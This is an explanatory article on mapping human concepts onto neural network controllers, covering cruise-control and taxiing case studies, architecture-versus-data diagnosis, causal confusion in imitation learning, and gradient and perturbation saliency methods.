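# Mapping Human Concepts onto the Parts of Neural Network Controllers with Saliency and Localisation Methods

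## What is a neural controller, and what would it mean to map a concept onto part of it?

A controller is the part of a system that chooses actions from observations, such as a thermostat that switches on a boiler or an autopilot that moves a rudder. In a neural controller, a neural network makes that choice, either alone or together with hand-written code. Engineers have trained such networks to drive cars, regulate engines and move robot arms. Some learned by imitating a human or an older controller, others by trial and error in a simulator. Training produces a large set of numbers that works more or less well, but no explanation of how it works. If the controller fails, an engineer will find no part of it labelled "obstacle" or "braking distance". Mapping concepts onto a controller means trying to add such labels after training and to learn whether the labelled parts contributed to the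 failure.

### An adaptive cruise controller

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver has set, but slows it to keep a distance if the car ahead comes too close. The engineering-software company MathWorks publishes a simulated version. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) included it in a benchmark of nine industrial systems in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*. They trained neural networks to replace the systems' conventional controllers.

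Networks for this job can be very small. They take in a few numbers, mainly the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars, and output one number, the acceleration of the rear car. In the simulation that *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (2024) describes, the rear car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 3.

The hidden layers sit between the inputs and the output, and each is a row of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which the units of the next layer receive. A whole layer's activations are h′ = σ(Wh + b), where h holds the previous layer's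 activations, W the weights and b the biases, and σ is the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every new reading.

*SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied two cruise-control networks. The smaller one has three hidden layers of ten units, with 200 weights connecting those layers. Networks that process images are far larger but are built the same way, except that a "unit" in a convolutional layer usually means a channel, a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A component is any identifiable part of a network, from a single weight to a whole module.

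A specification is a checkable statement of what the whole system must do. In the running example of Lyu and colleagues, the gap must be at least 10 metres at every moment of the run. Their experiments use a stricter specification, in which the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, and that speed must never exceed 30 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the gap must be at least 38 metres.

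### The closed loop

The cruise-control network in *NNV* (2020), a paper about a verification tool, issues a new command every tenth of a second. Each command changes the car's speed and so its gap to the car ahead, which changes the network's next inputs. This is a closed loop, and errors can build up in it because a small error soon puts the controller in a slightly worse situation.

Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second, the lead car travels at a steady 20, and the gap is 30 metres. If the rear car brakes as hard as it can, it closes a little under 17 metres before the speeds match, so the gap never falls below about 13 metres and the run meets the 10-metre specification. Now suppose the network outputs zero acceleration instead. Each such output shortens the gap by a metre. After one, full braking still meets the specification, and after three it only just does. After a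 fourth, the gap is 26 metres, and no later command can keep it above 10. The four outputs were identical, and the fourth made the violation unavoidable only because of the three before it. If the lead car had sped up a moment later, none of them would have mattered.

Unlike an image classifier's answer, a single acceleration command has no correct label to compare it with. Lyu and colleagues therefore judge commands only by the run they produce, because the specification applies to the run.

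When a network imitates a driver, the driver's own action at each moment is a poor substitute, because agreement with the driver is a poor guide to how well the network drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a range of steering networks in a simulator and compared their average error on recorded drives with how well they drove. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, partly because an average over single frames does not distinguish small errors to alternating sides, which make a car wobble, from a steady error to one side, which puts it off the road.

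The problem persists despite years of better models. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them had scores on a standard benchmark that judges each plan separately, and 86 to 95 per cent of their plans for turns succeeded. When all six drove through simulations reconstructed from real recordings, they passed 36 per cent of the turns on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

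The outcome of a run also depends on the system that the network controls. The cruise controller in *NNV* worked well with the simple car model it was trained on, but much less safely with a more realistic one, even though its weights had not changed.

Engineers usually want to know by how much a run met or broke its specification, and the robustness score measures this. For the 10-metre rule, the score is the smallest value of "gap minus 10" during the run. A run whose smallest gap is 14 metres scores 4, and one whose smallest gap is 7 metres scores −3. Song and colleagues explain that a larger score means a run was further from violation, and a negative score means a violation. If a specification joins several conditions with "and", its score is the lowest of their scores.

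Test engineers search for scenarios that push the score below zero. This procedure is called falsification, and *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) formulates it as an optimisation problem. The score reflects only the worst moment, so a car that is at 7 metres for an instant gets the same −3 as one that stays there for a minute. The score also doesn't show which command or weight went wrong.

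### End-to-end controllers and perception networks

The cruise-control network receives a gap that another device has already measured. Many controllers instead start from camera images, and they differ in how much of the task the neural network performs. An end-to-end controller goes from image to action in a single network. In a modular system, a perception network estimates some quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, and hand-written code turns the estimate into a command. One such perception network, TaxiNet, estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Many current driving networks fall between the two designs. They output a path for the next few seconds, and a separate controller converts it into commands to the vehicle. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) examines this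 arrangement.

The difference matters a lot for diagnosis. The distance to a car has a true value, so engineers can test a perception network on its own, one image at a time. *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) excludes perception networks for that reason and studies only networks that make decisions. Engineers can also inspect the distance estimate before it reaches the control code. An end-to-end network has no intermediate outputs to evaluate, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020). If such a network represents the distance to the car ahead, it does so as a pattern of activations, which engineers would have to find.

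### Concepts, attributions and interventions

In this field, a concept is a property that a person can name and label. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It defines a concept more precisely as a rule that assigns each input, or each part of an input, to one of a fixed set of classes. For the cruise controller, "too close" is a concept with the classes yes and no. The gap itself can also be a concept, with a range of values instead of classes.

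An attribution is a score for how much an input, a unit or a weight contributed to an output. One simple kind is a gradient, which measures how much the acceleration changes when the gap reading changes slightly. When the input is an image, each pixel gets a score, and a heat map of these scores is called a saliency map. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that such scores show which inputs matter for an output but not how the network processes them.

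Localisation is the search for the components that encode a concept or are responsible for a behaviour. An intervention is a deliberate change to the scene, an activation or a weight, made to see what the controller then does. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero.

Gao and colleagues intervened on the scene by rotating cars 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction. When the rotation was towards a model's weak side, the model failed roughly a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed. As a control, they also shifted cars sideways by 5 centimetres, a different kind of disturbance that should have little effect, and this caused 1 run in 176 to fail. Without such a control, an experimenter cannot tell whether an effect is specific to the intervention or would follow from any disturbance.

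### Three claims about one unit

Suppose an engineer notices that the activation of one unit in the cruise controller's second hidden layer rises and falls with the gap. She might conclude that the unit encodes the gap, that the controller uses the gap information there, or that the unit is responsible when the car comes too close. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

**The unit encodes the gap.** This means only that someone could read the gap off the unit's activation. To show it, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations, and test it on runs it has not seen. A good result can mislead in the cruise controller because the gap is already an input, so we would expect the early layers to carry it. Bush and colleagues addressed the same problem by training comparison probes on the raw game board, which did far worse than the probes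 trained on the network's activations.

Correlation can also make a unit appear to represent the wrong concept. A car that follows well under the stricter rule keeps a gap of about 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, so in steady traffic its gap and speed rise and fall together. A unit that tracks only speed will therefore look like one that tracks the gap. Telling them apart requires runs in which gap and speed do not change together, such as when another vehicle cuts in at high speed.

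**The controller uses the gap there.** *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the probing method, explains that a probe by itself cannot show whether a network uses the information the probe finds. An engineer can test this claim by intervening. With the real gap at 40 metres, the engineer sets the unit to the activation it normally has at 15 metres, leaves the rest of its layer unchanged, and watches the output. If the car brakes, the controller uses the unit in the way its label suggests. If the acceleration hardly changes, the unit may track the gap without affecting the output.

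A probe can sometimes read information that the network does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines a network that counts black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches and keeps a separate set of activations for each. Huang and Chang used activation patching, which here meant copying activations from a run on one image into a run on another, to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe on the patches that contained shapes could read the total with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet copying those patches' activations did not change the count. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but copying activations from the same patches changed the answer. In this one small network, at least, high probe accuracy was neither sufficient nor necessary for the network to use the information.

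Evidence is mixed on whether networks that act use the concepts that probes can read from their activations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that altering the activations from which a probe predicted each box's future direction changed how the boxes moved. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for robot controllers that take written instructions. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. Probes recovered the newly named object accurately from the activations, but in simulation the four controllers still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. The new wording did alter the controllers' intermediate action predictions, but it rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

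An intervention can also mislead. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues that an intervention should change or remove the whole of the target property and leave other properties alone. An intervention on the gap unit could fail both requirements. If other units also encode the gap, altering this one may have little effect even though the controller depends on the gap. The unit may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, so a change in braking might have nothing to do with the gap. If the unit's activation grows with the gap, ablating the unit by setting its activation to zero imitates a car directly ahead instead of removing the information.

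**The unit is responsible for the failure.** Testing this claim requires whole runs. The engineer takes scenarios in which the gap fell below 10 metres, changes the unit or its weights, and runs them again. The claim gains support if the robustness scores turn positive, runs that passed before still pass, and similar changes to other units do not have the same effect. Lyu and colleagues carried out the central step on eighteen faulty controllers, twelve with planted faults and six that had trained badly. They ranked the units by how likely they seemed to be at fault and let a search program adjust the weights of the top-ranked ones. The repair raised the share of test runs that met the specification from between 12 and 89 per cent, depending on the controller, to 100 per cent.

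That result shows that changing those weights was enough. It is harder to tell whether they caused the failures, because a network with hundreds of weights may allow many repairs. Suppose the cruise controller fails only when the lead car brakes sharply, because the network responds too weakly to the difference in speed. The gap unit is accurate, and the controller uses it correctly. An engineer could still remove every failure by strengthening the gap unit's influence, so that the car always follows at a greater distance. The unit would then pass the test for responsibility, although the network would still respond too weakly to the difference in speed.

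## When is the architecture to blame for a controller's failure?

The architecture of a network is everything its designers fix before training: which inputs it receives, how many layers it has and of what type, how its units connect, and whether it carries information from one time step to the next. Training then sets the weights. The architecture is to blame when no choice of weights would produce a good controller, and searching for a faulty unit is then a waste of effort. If poor training data led to bad weights instead, the same architecture will do better with other data.

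Engineers can use three tests to tell these cases apart. If they replace one component with a perfect substitute and the failures stop, they can narrow the search to that component. Retraining the same architecture on other data shows whether the component could have done better without a redesign, and training other architectures on the same data shows whether a redesign would have helped.

### Replacing the network in TaxiNet

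Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system, for a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. A forward-facing camera on the right wing films the runway. The network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway from each image, and hand-written code uses both estimates to steer. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the network that has 24 layers, five of them convolutional, and takes in images of 360 by 200 pixels.

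Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the whole system in a flight simulator. Boeing at first did not tell its university partners which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about where the network might fail. After the first round of experiments, they learned the training details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The results below come from that second round.

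Each run began at a random point along 2 kilometres of runway, with the plane up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The time of day, clouds and rain also varied. Since many runs began well away from the centreline, the researchers relaxed the specification to require that the plane come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. The plane met this specification in 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

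To find out why, the researchers plotted the robustness scores against each condition. The plane tracked the centreline badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway if it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. Poor performance between 2 and 3 pm on clear days was harder to explain, because the images were bright and the network did very well at noon, the brightest time. Under heavy cloud, the afternoon runs went better.

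Comparing images from different hours suggested that the plane's own shadow was causing the erratic afternoon performance. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and clouds make it much fainter. The researchers repeated the clear-sky runs with the simulator's shadows switched off, and the erratic performance disappeared. This showed that the shadow caused the trouble, but not which part of the system handled it badly.

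To find out whether the network or the steering code was at fault, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the exact position and heading from the simulator and reran the failed cases. All of them then met the specification. The steering code evidently worked when given correct values, so the researchers attributed all the failures to the network.

That conclusion is sound, but it compares the network with a standard of perfection that no camera network meets. Steering code that reacted more cautiously to sudden jumps in the estimates might also have tolerated some of the same errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with an imperfect substitute, a table of the network's measured error rates on 11,108 images, sorted into a few classes of position and heading. For example, the network classified the heading error correctly 67.5 per cent of the time when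 the true class was zero. From such a table, an engineer can calculate how likely the plane is to leave the taxiway, with or without a safeguard that rejects images when the network's neuron activations break certain rules. However, the calculation draws a new error at every step, whereas a shadow can stay in view and cause the same error many times in a row.

Engineers cannot run the substitution test inside an end-to-end controller, which has no intermediate output to replace. Even in TaxiNet, the test could not show whether the network's architecture or its training caused its errors.

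### Retraining TaxiNet on other images

Fremont and colleagues then generated new training images to cover a wide range of positions, times and weather. They kept the architecture, the number of images and the training settings the same. The retrained network met the specification in 82 per cent of runs, and the plane left the runway in 3.9 per cent. For another version, trained on images spread more evenly over the possible conditions, the figures were 83 per cent and 0.6 per cent. Performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds.

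Only the content of the images had changed, so the data must explain the improvement. The original architecture could already cope with shadows and dim mornings, but training on the original images had not produced weights that did so. Replacing the architecture would have taken a lot of unnecessary work.

The problem at the runway intersection was harder to fix. The researchers raised the share of training images taken near it from 20 to 50 per cent, and also included more from the start of the runway. The resulting network was the best of all, with 86 per cent of runs successful and 0.5 per cent leaving the runway. But the plane still typically strayed several metres from the centreline near the intersection, and it did worse than before along the rest of the runway.

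There are at least three possible reasons. The training set had a fixed size, so adding pictures of the intersection left fewer of everything else, and a larger set might have helped. The researchers favoured this explanation. The network might instead have been too small to learn both situations well. Or the images might not have contained the information the network needed, because both the centreline and the edge markings are hidden at the intersection. In that case, a network with a memory of its position a moment earlier might have got across where one given only a single image could not.

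The researchers trained the network that had 82 per cent success for longer, with 20 per cent more images. General images raised its success to 85 per cent, but images of the intersection lowered it to 73 per cent. They did not try another architecture, leaving a more complex one for future work. Retraining therefore rules out TaxiNet's architecture as the cause of the shadow and morning failures, but leaves open whether it caused the failure at the intersection. A failed retraining is weak evidence against an architecture, since some other set of images might still have worked.

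More recent driving networks also depend heavily on their training data, though to different degrees. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared two public versions of the driving network TransFuser that shared an architecture. One was trained on simulated drives and the other on real ones. On real camera images, the simulator-trained version was roughly nine to ten times less steady. In the same comparison for a second architecture, UniAD, the two versions differed by a factor of only 1.13. The effect of training data on one architecture is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

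### Neural circuit policies and their rivals

The third test holds the data fixed and changes the architecture. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents one of the best-known arguments that architecture matters. Its controller, or "policy", keeps a car in its lane. A convolutional network reduces each camera image to 32 features, and only 19 neurons, linked by 253 connections, then turn those features into a steering command.

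The design borrows loosely from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. An earlier paper, *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), took the circuit that makes the worm withdraw from a tap, adjusted its parameters, and used it for simple control tasks, where it performed significantly better than randomly wired circuits. Like the worm's circuit, the driving network is sparsely wired in layers. Of its 19 neurons, 12 are interneurons that receive the image features, 6 are command neurons that also connect to each other and so serve as a memory, and 1 is a motor neuron that produces the output.

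The neurons themselves are unusual too. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, write the change in a neuron's state x over time as

dx/dt = g₀(e₀ − x) + Σ g S(ay + b)(e − x)

The first term pulls x back to a resting level e₀. Each incoming connection in the sum pulls x towards its own target e, with a strength that depends on y, the activity at the other end of the connection, through a function S that lies between 0 and 1. Collecting the terms in x gives a decay rate of g₀ + Σ g S(ay + b) for the neuron's old state. This rate changes with the neuron's input, which is why its inventors call it a liquid time-constant neuron. In an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), the rate is fixed after training.

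The 2020 study compared the neural circuit policy with three far larger networks: a convolutional network, a 64-neuron CT-RNN, and a 64-neuron LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. Yuan (2020) reported in Synced, a technology news site, that the whole neural circuit policy was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and its control part 970 times sparser than the LSTM.

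The researchers compared the networks on recorded drives and in a real car on a private test track, where they added random noise at three strengths to the camera images. The LSTM predicted the human driver's steering best on the recordings but drove badly when noise was added. According to the paper, the neural circuit policy was the most robust despite its small size. In *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (AIhub, 2020), Hasani added that the role of every cell in any driving decision could be identified.

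This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the neural circuit policy differed from the other networks in neurons, wiring and size all at once. The researchers also had not searched exhaustively for the best training settings, so some of the other networks might have done better with more tuning. The new architecture also still needed suitable data. No network trained on public roads drove well on the test track, which was narrower and had no lane markings, so the team had to retrain all of them on recordings from the track.

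### Separating the wiring from the neurons

Farsang and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, later separated these factors. They trained five networks on the same summer and winter drives and tested each 125 times per season in VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recordings of real roads. The table shows the share of runs in which the car left the road. Moderate noise has a variance of 0.1 and heavy noise 0.2.

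| Neurons and wiring | Parameters | Winter, no noise | Summer, moderate noise | Summer, heavy noise | Winter, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 liquid neurons, sparse | 1,833 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| 19 liquid neurons, full | 6,365 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 2% |
| 19 CT-RNN neurons, sparse | 482 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| 64 CT-RNN neurons, sparse | 1,828 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| 64 CT-RNN neurons, full | 8,320 | 2% | 9% | 68% | 25% |

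The two networks in the last rows have the same type and number of neurons and differ only in their wiring. Under heavy noise, 68 per cent of the summer runs ended off the road with full wiring, compared with 5 per cent with sparse wiring, which is good evidence that architecture mattered here. The evidence that liquid neurons mattered is weaker. With the number of parameters matched, the ordinary neurons did better in summer and slightly worse in winter, but both differences were only a few runs. The fully wired CT-RNN, one of the rivals in the 2020 study, was by far the weakest of the five networks, so the original comparison made the liquid neurons look more important than they probably were.

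The fully wired network had every connection of the sparse network and many more. If training had set the extra weights to zero, the two would have behaved in essentially the same way. The fully wired network could therefore represent a controller that copes with the noise, but training did not produce one. Sparse wiring made a good solution easier to learn, and the same may be true of many architectures that outperform others.

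Sparse wiring also affected how closely the neurons' activity followed the road's curvature. Farsang and colleagues measured how strongly the two were correlated for each neuron. In summer, the average correlation was 0.57 in the sparse 64-neuron CT-RNN and 0.40 in the fully wired one. With liquid neurons, it was 0.66 with either wiring. These correlations only partly support Hasani's claim, because they show that neurons encode curvature, as expected in a network trained to output it, but don't show what any one neuron contributes to a decision.

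### Do other architectures drive better on the same data?

A much broader comparison, *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2022), had a different result. The researchers trained 21 image networks without memory on the same summer and winter drives. Nine were convolutional, and the other twelve cut each image into patches. The researchers tuned the training settings for each network separately and taught all of them to recover from bad positions on the road. Each network then steered a simulated car 200 times in each of five conditions.

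None of the 21 networks crashed in summer or winter, but all of them crashed in some runs in autumn, in spring and at night, conditions absent from the training data. Crash rates at night ranged from 16 to 67 per cent. The researchers concluded that more varied data would be a better solution than a new architecture.

Crash rates in new conditions still varied a lot, and size seems to explain part of the variation. Six of the patch-based designs had both a "tiny" and a "small" version. In five of the six, the tiny version crashed more often at night, and in one design it crashed in 62 per cent of runs, against 16 per cent for the small version. A follow-up paper with the same lead researcher, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (2024), found that scale improved driving in unseen conditions more than any choice of architecture did.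 Larger networks don't help in every task, though. *Closing the Loop* (Göhring, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that predict how other road users will move, and found that versions with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters sometimes led to equal or better driving.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, came closer to blaming the architecture. They trained several networks on 14 recordings of rural summer driving in dry daylight, then changed up to three conditions, such as the season, the weather or the type of road. In these new conditions, a simple fully connected network completed 36.9 per cent of its runs, a convolutional network 40.4 per cent, and a vision transformer, which works on image patches, 57.2 per cent. Lechner's 2022 comparison showed almost no such gap, with the plain convolutional network crashing in 145 of 1,000 runs and the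 small vision transformer in 131.

The two studies used the same simulator, so the training procedure is a likely reason for the disagreement. Mallak and Maalouf used the same training settings for all their networks, which may have suited some better than others. The 2022 study tuned the settings for each network and had training data from two seasons instead of one. The transformer's advantage may be real, but a comparison with shared settings cannot show whether it comes from the architecture or from settings that happened to suit it.

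The largest gain in Mallak and Maalouf's study came from giving the transformer features from large image networks that other groups had trained on vast collections of pictures. Success in new conditions rose to between 84 and 88.5 per cent. Adding these features changed both the architecture and, in effect, the training data. The most successful of these combinations needed more than two seconds per image, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels nearly 50 metres.

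They also found that the content of the driving data could matter as much as the quantity. A transformer trained on a single autumn recording succeeded in 51.5 per cent of runs in new conditions, while one trained on five spring recordings succeeded in 45.4 per cent. Adding night drives on rural roads to one network's training data raised its daytime success rate on urban roads from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent.

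Scores on recorded driving are a poor guide to how well a controller drives, and they can also hide differences between architectures. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) swapped the recurrent layer of a driving network for several alternatives, and all of them chose about 80 per cent of the steering actions correctly in a simple racing game. The choice of layer may still matter, because the LSTM's weakness in the 2020 study appeared only on the track.

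### What a network cannot know

The architecture is sometimes clearly at fault. A network that receives a single camera image cannot compute how fast the car ahead is approaching, because the same image could show a car getting closer or one pulling away. Vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, have the same limit if they receive one image at a time.

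Suppose a cruise controller receives only the gap to the car ahead and not the speeds. In half of the training examples with a gap of 30 metres, both cars travel at the same speed, and the right acceleration is zero. In the other half, the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, and the right response is to brake at 3 metres per second squared. The network must give the same output in both situations because its input is the same. If training minimises the squared error, as it commonly does, the best output is the average, which is to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared and is wrong in both situations. When the gap is closing, a car that kept braking at this rate would close about 33 metres before matching the speed of the car ahead, and so would hit it.

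More examples of the same kind would only bring the network closer to that average, and a larger network would do no better. The remedy is to supply the missing information by adding the speeds as inputs or giving the network earlier readings or a memory. An engineer can look for this kind of fault without inspecting the network, by searching the recordings for pairs of moments with nearly identical inputs but very different correct actions.

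Whether the missing information matters depends on the task. In Lechner's comparison of 21 networks, the simulated car drove at a constant speed and the networks only had to steer. The crash-free runs in summer and winter showed that a single image was enough for that. When the same researchers trained the networks to play Atari games, they gave them the four most recent frames.

### Copying the last action

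Giving a network its own history can cause a different failure. Suppose the cruise controller also receives its previous command, and learns from recordings of a human driver. In a recording of 1,000 commands, the driver changes the command only 20 times, so a network that repeats the previous command matches the driver 98 per cent of the time. But once the network controls the car, the previous command comes from the network instead of the driver. If it starts with zero acceleration, it will keep outputting zero acceleration, however close the car ahead gets.

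Researchers call this the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes it as a common form of causal confusion, in which a network that learns by imitation relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. In the related inertia problem, a driving network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and so may never set off again. Causal confusion can also occur without a history of observations. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, in which case it will fail when someone moves the bowl.

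De Haan and colleagues (2019) identified the general problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. The recordings contain all of the expert's inputs but don't show which ones the expert acted on. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes their two-stage remedy. First, a network learns a range of controllers, each based on a different set of assumed causes. The researchers then intervene to find out which set is right, for example by letting the controllers act and comparing the results. The number of possible sets doubles with every additional input, and de Haan and colleagues validated the method only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

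Later remedies use more prior knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents* assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue, which makes the problem easier and lets the network learn from recordings alone. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where humans looked during a task to guide the network's training towards the relevant parts of the image. It also describes an earlier method, OREO, which hides randomly chosen objects during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

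The most general remedy is to let the network act during training. In a procedure called DAgger, the network controls the car, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and the network trains on these as well. A network that copies its last command will soon reach situations where copying is wrong. Recovery data, which are recordings of a driver returning from a bad position, serve a similar purpose. Gao and colleagues used both methods to train driving models. They also note that a common error measure for recorded drives gives good scores to models that just extend the car's current motion. A network that copies its last command can therefore score well on recorded drives but fail when it controls the car.

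Mallak and Maalouf found that giving a controller past images can make it perform worse, even in the conditions it trained on. In those conditions, their vision transformer completed all its runs when it received one image at a time, but a version that received the last 16 images completed only 61 per cent. The 16 images included the latest one, so the failures were not due to missing information. A plausible explanation is that the controller copied its earlier steering, which a sequence of images reveals, but the study did not test this. An engineer could test it by altering the earlier images, leaving the latest one unchanged, and checking whether the steering follows the altered images.

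Researchers have disagreed about the cause. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier paper blamed covariate shift, in which a controller's own errors lead it into situations that its training data did not cover, rather than causal confusion. The two explanations suggest different repairs. An engineer should collect more data if certain situations are missing, but may do better to remove or disguise an input if the network has wrongly learned to rely on it. The 2026 paper considers the problem unsolved under either explanation, since each known case has needed its own fix or the expensive help of an expert during training.

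A network that receives its previous action can, in principle, learn to ignore it. The architecture permits the right controller, just as the fully wired CT-RNN permitted the sparse one, but copying the previous action is easier to learn. In many cases, enough examples of the driver changing course would make copying less effective. The 2026 paper describes a stricter case, in which part of what the network had to imitate was already among its inputs. Copying that input solved the training problem exactly, and more data of the same kind could not have changed that. An engineer who retrained such a network on more recordings would see it fail again and might wrongly conclude that it was too small, when the fault lay in the combination of its inputs and its training target.

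## What does a saliency map of a controller show, and does the controller use what it highlights?

A network that copies its last command, or finds a cup by looking for the bowl beside it, relies on the wrong part of its input. Engineers would like to notice this before the controller fails, and they most often try a saliency map. If the map of a driving network is brightest over the lane markings, the network may steer by them. To judge whether it does, engineers need to know what the map's scores measure and test whether changing the markings changes the steering.

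### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. If a controller turns the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on into an output F, the score of input i is

Sᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

Gradients are quick to compute, even for every pixel of an image, but they describe only the effect of very small changes in xᵢ.

Suppose a cruise controller brakes with strength

brake = max(0, 1 − 0.05d)

where d is the gap in metres and 1 means full braking. At a gap of 30 metres, 1 − 0.05d is −0.5, so the controller does not brake. It does not brake at 29 or 31 metres either, so the gradient is zero, as if the controller ignored the gap. Yet at 10 metres it brakes at half strength, and the gap is the only thing it responds to.

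Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a similar example to argue that gradients fail a basic requirement. If two inputs differ in a single number and lead to different outputs, that number should get a score other than zero. Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents missing information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

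IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of d = 0, the gradient of the brake example is −0.05 for the first 20 metres of the path and zero for the last 10. The average is −0.033, and multiplying it by 30 gives a score of −1, which equals the change in the output from full braking at 0 metres to none at 30. The scores of all the inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

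The score depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline gap of 10 metres, it is −0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero, but this controller's output is zero only at gaps of 20 metres or more. From any of those baselines, the output stays at zero along the path to 30 metres, so the score is zero again. A black baseline causes a similar problem in camera images. Since xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for a black pixel, a completely black shadow on a runway would score zero however strongly it affected the steering.

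Two complete methods can also disagree about the same controller. Suppose a controller computes one command for holding its speed and another for keeping its distance, and applies the smaller. If the commands are 1 and 3 and the baseline for both is 0, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the smaller command. Shapley values, the basis of the popular method SHAP, assign half to each command because they average each one's effect over every order in which the two could change from baseline to actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

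### Blurring part of the image

Another way to score part of an image is to alter it and measure how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for networks that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Gradient maps of these networks were hard to read, partly because the small changes that a gradient describes need not look like anything in the game. Covering part of the screen with a grey square was no better, because the square adds new edges. They therefore blurred a small region:

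I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is largest at the chosen pixel and fades towards zero around it. When the region contains the ball in Pong, the blur makes the ball's position less certain. The score of the region is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. The researchers calculated a score for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80-by-80 frame. They drew a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of its future points.

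Because the change in output is squared, the score shows how much the region matters but not which action it favours. The score also depends on how much the input is changed. In the brake example, changing the gap from 30 to 25 metres gives a score of zero, while changing it to 10 gives ½ × 0.5², or 0.125.

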